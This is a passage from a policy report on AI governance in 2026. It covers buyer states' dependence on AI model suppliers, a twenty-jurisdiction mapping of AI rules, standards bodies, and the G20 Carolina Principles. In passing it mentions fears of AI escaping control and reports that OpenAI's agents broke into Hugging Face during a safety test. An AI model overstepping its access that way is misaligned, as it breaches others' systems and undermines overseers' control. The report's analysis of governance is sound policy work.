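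The simplest solution is to leave police, armed forces and intelligence services out of the standard. The Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act already exclude national security, as a text on EU Monitor points out. That exclusion is a serious gap in a human rights treaty, but it would do less damage in a standard on dependence, because hospitals, schools and benefits offices would keep their protection and the police would get no help with switching. Agencies that wanted the same protection could negotiate it themselves. The Pentagon has the bargaining power to do so, and even it allowed up to 180 days to replace Claude.

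Leaving these agencies out would not protect other customers from their disputes. After the Pentagon's designation, some companies said they would stop using Claude in government work to avoid trouble. If a firm sells one product to both hospitals and the armed forces, a dispute over surveillance and weapons might lead it to change the model for all of them, and the hospitals would then have to test their letters again.

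## What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

In July 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, claimed that states that disagree about surveillance and trade may still be writing similar rules for the most dangerous AI. A month later, Schwab and colleagues published a mapping of the rules that twenty jurisdictions had adopted or drafted, which can be used to check this claim. Many governments have written about the same subjects, but few have put much of what they wrote into binding law.

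### The claim of convergence

The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposes a global compact on extreme AI risks. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the report finds that countries as diverse as the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea are adopting complementary approaches to these risks. The Forbes article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) summarizes the argument well. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which hosted the report's launch, republished the article without endorsing its views.

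The article describes four kinds of agreement:

- Governments fear the same dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape control.
- They are beginning to single out the most powerful models by the computation used in training, at roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations.
- They want someone to test these models for dangerous capabilities before release.
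- They want companies to report serious incidents quickly, perhaps within 72 hours.

It compares these measures to the early rules on aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, which also began with narrow, practical steps.

Much of the article's evidence is not law, including testing by a Shanghai laboratory and a framework from the Emirati company G42. Under the American executive order of June 2026, developers can refuse a request for up to 30 days of early access to their models. The bill that would set an American compute threshold is a discussion draft. The state laws are better evidence, since California requires companies to report critical safety incidents and New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting them.

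Even complete agreement on these points would do little to limit dependence, because a supplier could test its model, report every incident and still withdraw it overnight.

### How the researchers chose and searched

Schwab and colleagues chose nineteen countries and the EU, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. They looked for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets, regional rule-makers or participants in international talks. They also sought a wide regional spread and considered which languages the team could read. France and Canada qualified because, by outside estimates, their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, had not trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The sample is not random, so its percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions.

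Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, bills, official guidance and national strategies for provisions in four areas:

- duties to assess systemic risk
- duties to evaluate a model or verify claims about it
- prohibitions, and arrangements for detecting breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

The researchers included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed a risk specific to such systems. They left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret. An AI model helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

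They also coded an area as a confirmed absence if a full search found nothing and an outside expert on the jurisdiction knew of nothing more. If they were unsure that they had seen everything relevant, they coded it as uncertain. This improves on most policy trackers, which cannot distinguish a country without a rule from one that nobody has checked. The dataset contains 205 confirmed absences, which cannot be the number of gaps because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations.

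The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the areas, according to the paper's abstract, though its conclusion gives fifteen. The higher figure includes Chile, whose only text is a bill that has been before the legislature since 2024. Just 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law in force. The EU and Brazil have more than half of these, and ten jurisdictions have none.

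### Fears and prohibitions

Of the provisions on assessing risk, 21 mention cyber risks, 15 mention manipulation or threats to democracy, 11 mention loss of control, and 11 mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

They have rarely forbidden anything because of these dangers. Of the 127 prohibitions, one concerns such weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. The police can enforce a ban on a use, such as faking a candidate's voice during an election, only after somebody has made the recording. If a law banned the release of models with a dangerous capability, such as guiding an amateur through making nerve gas, a laboratory could test for it before release.

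Different governments' rules on the same danger may have little in common. On loss of control, Emirati ethics guidelines reject AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, while an assessment framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a way to shut systems down. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions. The EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. No two of these have the same threshold or trigger, so negotiators have no common rule to copy into a treaty.

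Prohibitions are more common where older law already covered the conduct, as with sexual images of children. Surveillance is the subject of more binding prohibitions than any other in the sample, including EU bans on certain practices and limits on live facial recognition. This counts against the view that surveillance is the hardest subject for binding rules. But at least eight of the twelve surveillance prohibitions come from the EU, so they show what its members could accept together and are not evidence of agreement among twenty governments.

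### Thresholds, tests and reports

Only the EU and South Korea make duties depend on a property of the model itself. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ training operations and South Korea's is 10²⁶. South Korea also requires that the model be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its effects could be. The EU would presume that a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while South Korea's rules for the most powerful models would not cover it. The proposed international band is wide enough that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations could fall under the rules or outside them, depending on which end of the band a government chose.

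Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, but only six are binding. Two of the six, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. The inclusion of South Korea is inconsistent with the claim in the paper's abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds developers in this way. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow organisations to assess themselves. Most provisions that require a safety test do not define what counts as passing. Only two address how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which is the most useful question about biological weapons. One is in the EU's code and the other is in British guidance.

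Incident reporting is the least developed area. The researchers found 27 provisions on it, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Only three provisions state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that requires reports of adverse events involving generative AI in the courts within 72 hours. It is the only rule in the sample with a simple 72-hour deadline. Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours, while many other texts use the word "promptly" or set no deadline.

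None of this proves that governments disagree. A country with no frontier developer may share the fear of biological weapons but see little point in passing a law for companies in California. The sample also leaves out the United States and China, where GCSP finds much of its evidence. California's law uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as South Korea's, so the two supplier states could be closer than the sample suggests.

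The claim is weaker for some of the other countries it names. The article states that Brazil has passed a law, but Brazil's general AI bill has been in the legislature since 2023, and the binding rules Schwab and colleagues found there cover narrower subjects such as courts and elections. ICT4Peace lists South Africa among the converging countries, but the researchers found no relevant provision there, and its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. The Strategic Foresight Group also describes most existing frameworks as regulating the companies that build and run advanced systems, but in these twenty jurisdictions most binding duties fall on others, such as online platforms or courts.

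### Why counting provisions can mislead

The number of provisions is a poor guide to how much a country requires.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions found | Binding and in force |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 |
| India | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 |
| Israel | 8 | 0 |
| South Africa | 0 | 0 |

The UK's twelve binding provisions are all in two laws, one on online safety and the other on crime and policing. None of them imposes a duty on developers of foundation models. The UK's AI Security Institute runs some of the most thorough tests anywhere, but only on models that companies choose to submit.

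South Korea has fewer than half as many provisions, but its law includes a definition, a threshold, and duties to assess and evaluate models. Its weak point is that the Framework Act created no channel for reporting serious incidents, though the government was consulting on new rules in the summer of 2026. Until then, the only reporting provision was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

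Japan has no binding provision, yet its companies may feel more pressure than British ones. A Japanese expert told the researchers that businesses understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Under a June 2026 guideline, government buyers of generative AI check a system before release and again after a major model update. A public hospital could use the same check whenever the model behind its letter-drafting tool changes.

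Governments can also do less than their rules say, as the slow enforcement of the EU's prohibitions shows. Schwab and colleagues read the rules and asked experts to check their interpretation, but did not examine whether companies comply with them or regulators enforce them.

### Reliance on a few providers

The mapping does leave room for dependence. Schwab and colleagues treat reliance on a few model or computing providers as a systemic risk, along with related problems such as lock-in, but a provision on it counts only if it meets three conditions:

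1. The risk could impair all or part of a sector and seriously harm the wider economy.
2. It comes from general-purpose AI, not from the structure of markets in general.
3. The provision directs a particular body to assess the risk or keep it under review.

A law would probably qualify if it required a health ministry to study each year what would happen if the hospitals' main language model failed. A law requiring every hospital to sign a contract with a second supplier would not qualify, because it makes hospitals prepare for a risk without requiring anyone to assess it, though it might be more useful to patients.

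The paper does not report how many provisions meet the three conditions, but its other figures suggest that few do. Five provisions on risk assessment mention concentration of power. Two provisions have an authority monitor the market rather than the models, and both come from the British competition regulator's 2024 review of foundation models. The regulator committed to monitoring partnerships between companies in this market, but its documents are not legally binding.

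These figures probably understate what governments do about dependence. The EU's DORA, which makes banks keep contract registers and exit plans, is not among the 101 documents because it applies to digital services in general. But it may do more to limit reliance on foundation models than any law in that set. The mapping shows only that states have rarely addressed dependence in rules written for AI.

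A more serious gap is in handling failures shared by several organisations. Every reporting duty in the sample requires one organisation to report on its own model, product or service. Suppose the model behind five hospitals' letter-drafting tools starts to confuse two drugs. A hospital that sees a single error may report nothing, because many countries handle AI incidents through older reporting systems triggered by data breaches, outages or suspicious payments. Even if all five hospitals report, none of the 101 documents gives any body the job of combining reports across models and users to find a common cause.

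Financial rules are a better template because they already require firms to group related incidents by root cause. A health regulator could group incidents this way across hospitals if each report named the AI model and version the product uses. Countries could then compare their results without first agreeing on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

### A second assessment, with the supplier states included

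In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions. The group answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public evidence available by 31 August 2026, then used the answers to grade it on 22 indicators. The top two of the five grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

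Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, reached that level on the indicator that includes supply-chain security. The indicator also covers training data, data protection, rules for open models and official investigations. Its one question about supply-chain requirements concerns the security of outside components, not how easily a customer could replace them, so the indicator does not measure dependence.

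On incident reporting, the assessment supports Schwab and colleagues. Only about a quarter of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so adding the two supplier states makes little difference. But the grades show whether a country has certain arrangements, not whether American and Chinese rules are compatible. Qiao and colleagues also counted an arrangement as missing if they found no public evidence of it, which may lower the grades of less open governments.

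Countries did best on setting standards, where about two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements. To reach that level, a country needed national AI standards, participating membership of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and one supporting arrangement such as a certification scheme. Most of these countries therefore already have a vote in a body that could write a standard on dependence, though membership doesn't show how much influence they have. By contrast, few of them have systems for sharing information about incidents across borders.

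### Should middle powers regulate developers at all?

Anton Leicht, a critic of current approaches to AI safety, thinks that middle powers are trying to regulate the wrong companies. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU's AI Act, the leading attempt to constrain frontier developers from outside, has faltered through repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement. International agreements cannot bind an American government that considers control over domestic AI development a strategic necessity. He also argues that countries without a frontier developer suffer the disruption AI causes but receive few of its benefits. Leicht concludes that these countries should concentrate on how people and organisations use AI within their borders.

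Schwab and colleagues reply that these countries have largely done so already. Most of their rules cover government purchasing, online platforms, financial firms and other users of AI, which the researchers see as a distinct approach rather than a failed attempt to copy the EU. But they don't accept that rules for models are pointless. Eleven jurisdictions have created bodies that evaluate AI, and outside the EU those bodies cannot act on what they find. A government could give its body that power without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban.

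Leicht seems too pessimistic about the EU, whose rules for developers of foundation models took effect on schedule even as other parts of the AI Act were delayed. His argument is stronger for smaller countries. Canada could give its AI safety institute the power to order changes to a model, but an American developer might leave the Canadian market rather than comply. If Canadian hospitals could not work without the model, the government would probably back down.

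Leicht's advice is mostly good for dependence, since a government doesn't need the developer's consent to make its hospitals keep a fallback. But rules on the use of AI have so far mainly covered matters such as faked images, online content and the state's own systems, and include little about what users should do if a model disappears.

Leicht also distinguishes between two kinds of purchasing condition. One requires evidence from suppliers, whatever country their model comes from. The other favours domestic suppliers, which he regards as a first step towards harmful protectionism. A health ministry would be setting the first kind of condition if it asked bidders to show that their tools also work with a second developer's model. If it also required the two developers to be in different countries, nationality would matter, though the ministry could still accept a second developer from any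 country except the first developer's.

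## Standards bodies and AI safety institutes as hosts

If a health ministry wants hospital suppliers to prove that their products work with a second model, it needs a test that suppliers accept and other ministries recognise. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI could write one, since it has a wide membership and an established procedure. Government AI safety institutes know much more about the models than the committee does. The leading American developers want a standards body of their own. None of these groups seems to have worked on dependence so far.

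### The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI

ISO and IEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes it as the most active and established body in international AI standards. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members, including the United States and China, and 26 observers. By then it had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more.

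Much of the early work of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, was on vocabulary and management. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and requires an organisation to decide who is responsible for AI, assess the risks, keep records and correct what goes wrong. Outside auditors check the organisation, not the model's answers, so a well-run company could be certified and still sell a tool that mixes up drug names.

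More recent work deals with the systems themselves. The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI has parts on red teaming (adversarial testing) and on the quality of systems that answer text prompts. A common testing method would let ministries in Oslo and Nairobi count errors in discharge letters the same way.

The committee is slow even compared with its parent organisations. It began its main terminology standard in 2018 and published it in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, then had to start on an amendment about generative AI. According to the 2024 paper, ISO and IEC typically revise standards every five years, though a committee can start sooner. They also charge for most of their standards, so a small hospital has to pay to read the requirements.

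ISO and IEC act on proposals from their members and don't set their own agenda, but any buyer state could have its national body propose a standard on dependence.

### Existing standards on switching and continuity

None of the committee's main standards requires a user to be able to replace a model, and no well-known draft would either. ISO/IEC 42001 includes measures on suppliers and on recording the resources an AI system uses. The firm behind the letter-drafting tool could meet them by recording which model it rents and checking that the developer's practices fit its own policy. It would not have to name a second model or find out how long switching would take.

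The committee's quality standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, comes closer. It extends a general software standard that lists replaceability as one aspect of quality. Replaceability means how well one product can replace another for the same purpose in the same environment. That is almost exactly what the hospital needs to know about its backup, but the standard does not specify how replaceable a hospital's model has to be.

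Other committees have dealt with parts of the problem. ISO 22301, on business continuity, requires an organisation to identify which activities it cannot interrupt for long, plan for a disruption and rehearse the plan. ISO/IEC 19941 covers moving data and applications between cloud services. A spreadsheet program should give the same totals after such a move, but the existing standards don't cover cases where a tool sends the same notes and instructions to a different model and gets a different letter.

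A standard on model dependence could therefore be short. It could take the continuity plan from ISO 22301 and the idea of replaceability from ISO/IEC 25059. It could then add a time limit for switching models and a test of whether the replacement makes the same mistakes as the original, which is the only part that would need much new research.

### The ITU, where governments vote

Standards bodies vote at ISO and IEC, while 194 governments vote at the ITU. The ITU also runs an annual AI summit and focus groups that do preparatory work for AI standards.

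The 2024 paper presents ISO and IEC as more promising than the ITU. It cites a 2023 Carnegie Endowment study in which Sheehan and Feldgoise report complaints that weak procedures at the ITU let through low-quality or politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies had stopped taking part. The Chinese draft on facial recognition supports the complaint about quality, although governments eventually stopped it.

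The ITU has one advantage as a host for an agreement on limiting dependence. Unlike national standards bodies, the governments that vote there can order a company to cut off its customers, so they could agree to give up that power. But ITU technical standards are also voluntary, so an American vote for continued access would not bind the American government.

ITU treaties bind governments, and one of them already covers cut-offs. Under Article 35 of the ITU's constitution, a member state may suspend international telecommunication services, wholly or in part, as long as it immediately notifies the other members through the Secretary-General. A similar clause for AI would not have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June 2026, but Article 35 suggests that powerful states will accept a duty to announce cut-offs while keeping the right to make them.

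Even that might be hard to negotiate now. When governments met in Dubai in 2012 to revise the ITU's telecommunication regulations, only 89 of 144 delegations signed, and the United States refused, mainly because it feared that governments would gain more control over the internet.

### What the AI safety institutes do together

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British and American institutes were among the first. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded an international network of these institutes.

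The British institute has since replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network also dropped the word in December 2025, when it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' joint work fairly well.

In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method could change the results. If one laboratory lets a model write three letters and scores the best, while another scores only the first, they will report different error rates for the same model.

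Singapore led a second exercise, in which the institutes ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards and the reliability of automated grading varied between languages. A third exercise tested agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with other software) for problems such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

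None of these exercises measured how easily a user could replace a model, or whether two models fail on the same cases. But the institutes have already done much of what such a test would involve. They have agreed on a method, translated the cases, divided the work and compared machine grading with human judgement. They can also test open-weight models without asking a company's permission.

The institutes need permission to test closed models, and the American institute, CAISI, is well placed to get it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements in May to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The other institutes would probably need help from CAISI or the developers to test a closed model as thoroughly.

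China is not a member of the network. In 2024 it had no formal safety institute, although the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did some similar work. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The network can still download and test Chinese open-weight models, and the results would give a hospital looking for a fallback model most of the information it would want. The network would find it harder to learn how the developers trained the models or when they plan to stop supporting them.

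### Three models for cooperation

The 2024 paper proposes three ways for safety institutes to help write standards. In the first, the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024, all allies or partners of the United States, write standards for themselves. The second either adds China to that group or includes only the American and Chinese institutes. In the third, the institutes work through SC 42. The paper rates each option as follows.

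| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, testing methods |
| United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, interfaces between systems |

One reason for SC 42's low expertise rating is that national standards bodies are generalists that collect views from people in their own countries. The paper raises the concern that companies will supply most of those views. An AI safety institute could correct this by advising its national body or by nominating an expert to a working group.

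Cooperation among the Seoul signatories has come closest to happening. Nine of the eleven, all except Germany and Italy, were founding members of the institutes' network, along with Kenya. But the network has mostly produced tests and advice on methods, not standards. The paper anticipated this difficulty, noting that the American institute had a formal role in standards but most of the others would need a wider mandate and more staff.

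The American and Chinese institutes have no comparable arrangement for writing standards together, though their governments have begun to talk. In *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, Ruberry (2026) describes tentative American outreach to Beijing in September, including a possible hotline. SC 42 already existed when the paper appeared, but the institutes had largely stayed out of its work.

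The table also implies that a dependence agreement should have more than one host. A test for shared mistakes would suit the institutes. A common format that lets the hospital's tool send its requests to any developer's model is an interface, so SC 42 should write it, with as many countries as possible taking part. Rules on announcing and recovering from outages would suit talks between the United States and China, because their companies run the services, but such talks would leave out nearly all the customers.

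The paper does not treat the three groups as alternatives. Institutes could draft a method quickly among themselves and then submit it to SC 42 to become an international standard. That seems the best route for the test of shared mistakes, because several countries will know whether the method works by the time the committee votes.

### OpenAI's proposal for standards led by the United States

On 21 September 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls on the United States to lead an international effort on standards for frontier models. A main concern is recursive self-improvement, the company's term for AI systems that take over more of the work of developing their successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, sets out what the standards could cover:

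- **Measurement.** Common ways to measure progress towards self-improvement, and how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company.
- **Human oversight.** Rules that include which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person.
- **Incidents.** A shared way to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

CAISI and national industry bodies would run the work, building on the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They would consult academics, independent experts, and developers of both open and closed models. The standards should not favour any company, country or business model.

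Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. They would not be licences or require anyone to submit a model for review before release. OpenAI compares this to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority. The comparison with finance is fair in the case of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). But national regulators in both fields have strong powers over companies at home, and the United States mostly lacks such powers over AI developers.

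None of the three areas covers a customer's ability to leave a supplier. The work on incidents could still help hospitals if the negotiators counted a sudden loss of service as an incident. A common report form would also help regulators trace errors in several countries to one model. OpenAI's own example is a different sort of incident, in which its agents broke into the software repository Hugging Face during a safety test.

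A serious objection to the proposed US leadership is that most of the countries on OpenAI's list depend on American companies for their best models. Because they cannot leave those companies, they would be in a weak position in negotiations led by the United States. If Canada wanted an overnight withdrawal to count as a severe incident, it would have to argue against the government that ordered one in June. That order came from the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

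American leadership can still be useful. NIST, also part of the Commerce Department, runs facial recognition tests that Chinese companies enter and foreign buyers trust. Others can check the results, which do not oblige the United States to do anything. The objection is much stronger for rules on how suppliers must treat their customers, since a supplier state has an interest in keeping those rules weak. Buyer states could reasonably use measurement standards from a US-led group and write their own rules on notice and replacement.

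China's participation is also doubtful. Its institutions are not on OpenAI's list, and ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asks whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards. Beijing probably would not, at least if the effort were described that way. Chinese experts might more easily accept the same text from SC 42, where they have a vote.

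OpenAI also supports a separate effort, the Appia Foundation, which aims to make safety practices interoperable across organisations, jurisdictions and the supply chain, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Interoperable practices would let one country's regulator use a safety assessment from another, but they would not let a hospital move its tool from one company's model to another's.

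### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on this with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

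Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modeling their planned AI safety organization on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on something similar for AI. The three companies initially wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

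The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies would form the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

The plan covers standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Li reports that the working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. The body would also decide which models are powerful enough to need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round.

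Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the planned authority's enforcement powers. In this respect, the authority differs from FINRA. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a developer that left the new body, or never joined, could go on selling its models as before.

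Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his larger rivals writing them. His worry is reasonable because expensive tests could drive out the small developers that a hospital might want as a second supplier.

The companies could, however, address dependence faster than anyone else. They decide when to retire their own models, so the three of them could promise a year's notice as early as next week. They could also agree on a common format for requests. The reported plans include neither measure, which is unsurprising because both would make it easier for customers to leave. Competition authorities would also want to examine any agreement among rivals on terms of sale.

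The White House has accepted self-regulation for now. In late September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The plan is voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Meta and Nvidia had resisted a new regulator, and may have signed because the commitment demands much less than a regulator would.

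### What rivals can work on without losing an advantage

American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, but their governments have cooperated much less. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which technical work governments in that position could safely do together.

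Rival states have shared safety technology in worse times. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The Americans gained too, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

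Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which joint work on AI safety could backfire. It could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could reveal secrets, for example through a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. It could also give one side a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both will use.

Of the four areas they assess, they find that verification (ways to check another party's claims about its AI) and shared protocols (agreed procedures) may be particularly suitable for cooperation. They judge only which areas are relatively safe for rivals to work on together, and leave the benefits of each for others to study, so they do not claim to have found the best areas.

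Rules on dependence do well on these criteria. For example, a protocol for announcing an outage would have the developer state which version has failed, since when, and which functions still work. This would not make anyone's model more capable, and it would reveal little that customers would not soon learn anyway. The same is true of a procedure for switching a hospital to a second model within 24 hours.

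Other parts need more care. A shared set of difficult medical cases could help a weaker developer improve, though other governments seem to have little reason to object if a rival's model gets better at spelling drug names. A joint list of the models that run each country's power grid would reveal far too much. If American and Chinese engineers wrote testing software together, it could contain a back door, so each country would do better to write its own software to a common specification and compare results on the same practice cases.

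Bucknall and colleagues call that last arrangement coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, as opposed to collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. A technical standard suits coordination because two states that don't trust each other can both follow it without sharing a laboratory.

### Comparing the hosts

| Host | Speed | Members | Expertise | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
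| SC 42 | Often three or four years | 39 participating countries in 2024, including the United States and China | Broad, less deep on frontier models | None, but laws and contracts can adopt its standards |
| ITU | Months to years, depending on the procedure | 194 governments | Mainly telecommunications | None for technical standards; treaties bind the states that join |
| Institutes' network | Probably months for a joint test | Ten founders, without China | Deep on testing | None as a network |
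| OpenAI's proposed group | Not yet known | The United States and countries with institutes | Deep on testing | Left to each government |
| Companies' body | Potentially months | Three American developers at first | Deepest on their own models | Undecided |

No host in the table could force a developer to give notice or a hospital to keep a backup. This hardly matters for the backup, because a health ministry can enforce the rule through its purchasing. The ministry mainly needs good wording to put in its contracts, so a host's speed and expertise matter more than its formal power.

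The institutes should therefore write the first version of the test for shared mistakes with hospital staff, since people who study cyberattacks and biological weapons don't necessarily know what goes wrong on a ward. A few ministries could then use the test in contracts while SC 42 turns it into a standard. If the committee started in January 2027 and took four years, the standard would appear in early 2031, but patients in those countries would not have had to wait for it. SC 42 could publish sooner by issuing a Publicly Available Specification.

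SC 42 also gives buyer states their best chance of outvoting the supplier states, because the American government has one vote in 39 there. It would be hard to overrule in the institutes' network or in a group led by CAISI, because it has the closest access to the models that everyone wants to test.

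## The agreements and rival bodies of 2026

A committee or a network of institutes could write a standard on dependence, but only if governments want one. In 2026 governments signed several texts on AI and discussed it at almost every summit. The texts with the most signatories mention neither policing nor reliance on a few AI models. Some smaller agreements between buyer states address dependence, though they mostly promise investment and cooperation.

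### The Carolina Principles

On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, adopted the Carolina Principles, which the United States had proposed. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every member agreed and that the principles are not binding. The ministers, however, signed only as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". That wording may be meant to account for the possible absence of South Africa, which President Trump had said he would not invite to the 2026 summit.

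The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) sets out 24 aims that cover a technology from research to everyday use. Under the principles, governments should apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate and write new ones only to fill gaps. They should also promote standards, including international ones, that specify results and leave the method open.

The text calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Press reports described the text as advice against creating new AI regulators, but it contains no such advice and refers throughout to "emerging technologies", never to AI.

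A rule requiring hospitals to test a second model would fit these principles quite well. Health ministries already regulate hospitals, and the rule would specify a result (discharge letters keep going out) without prescribing a technology. The EU's DORA does much the same for banks. An international body with power over American developers would not fit.

In a longer statement issued at the same meeting, the G20 ministers treated industrial supply chains and AI models differently. They want "resilient, diversified supply chains" for industry and propose sharing data on production capacity so that governments can monitor disruptions in real time. On AI models, they affirm that consumers will decide which ones suit them "through free market competition". But a patient has no say in which model drafts their discharge letter, and the doctor may not know which one it is. Buyer states could reasonably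 ask why governments should monitor their supply of industrial goods, such as magnets, but not of AI models.

TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) suggests that the United States and China both signed because they benefit from weak outside restrictions. This is plausible, but China regulates AI in some detail at home, so the sovereignty clause probably appealed to Beijing more than the preference for light rules. The European Commission had reservations, and its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to weaknesses that rogue AI models had exposed.

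The G20's leaders had not met by 5 December. Their summit is due in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026. Обновляется* (Волков, 2026). *Заключить контакт* (Базанов и Костина, 2026) reports that negotiators were still arguing over the declaration on 4 December, mainly because the United States wanted to rewrite trade rules in a way that would legitimise its tariffs. The leaders may endorse the Carolina Principles, but their endorsement would not make the principles binding.

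### The Call for Control and the Paris declaration

Finland and Norway launched a very different text on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that another country had joined by the next day.

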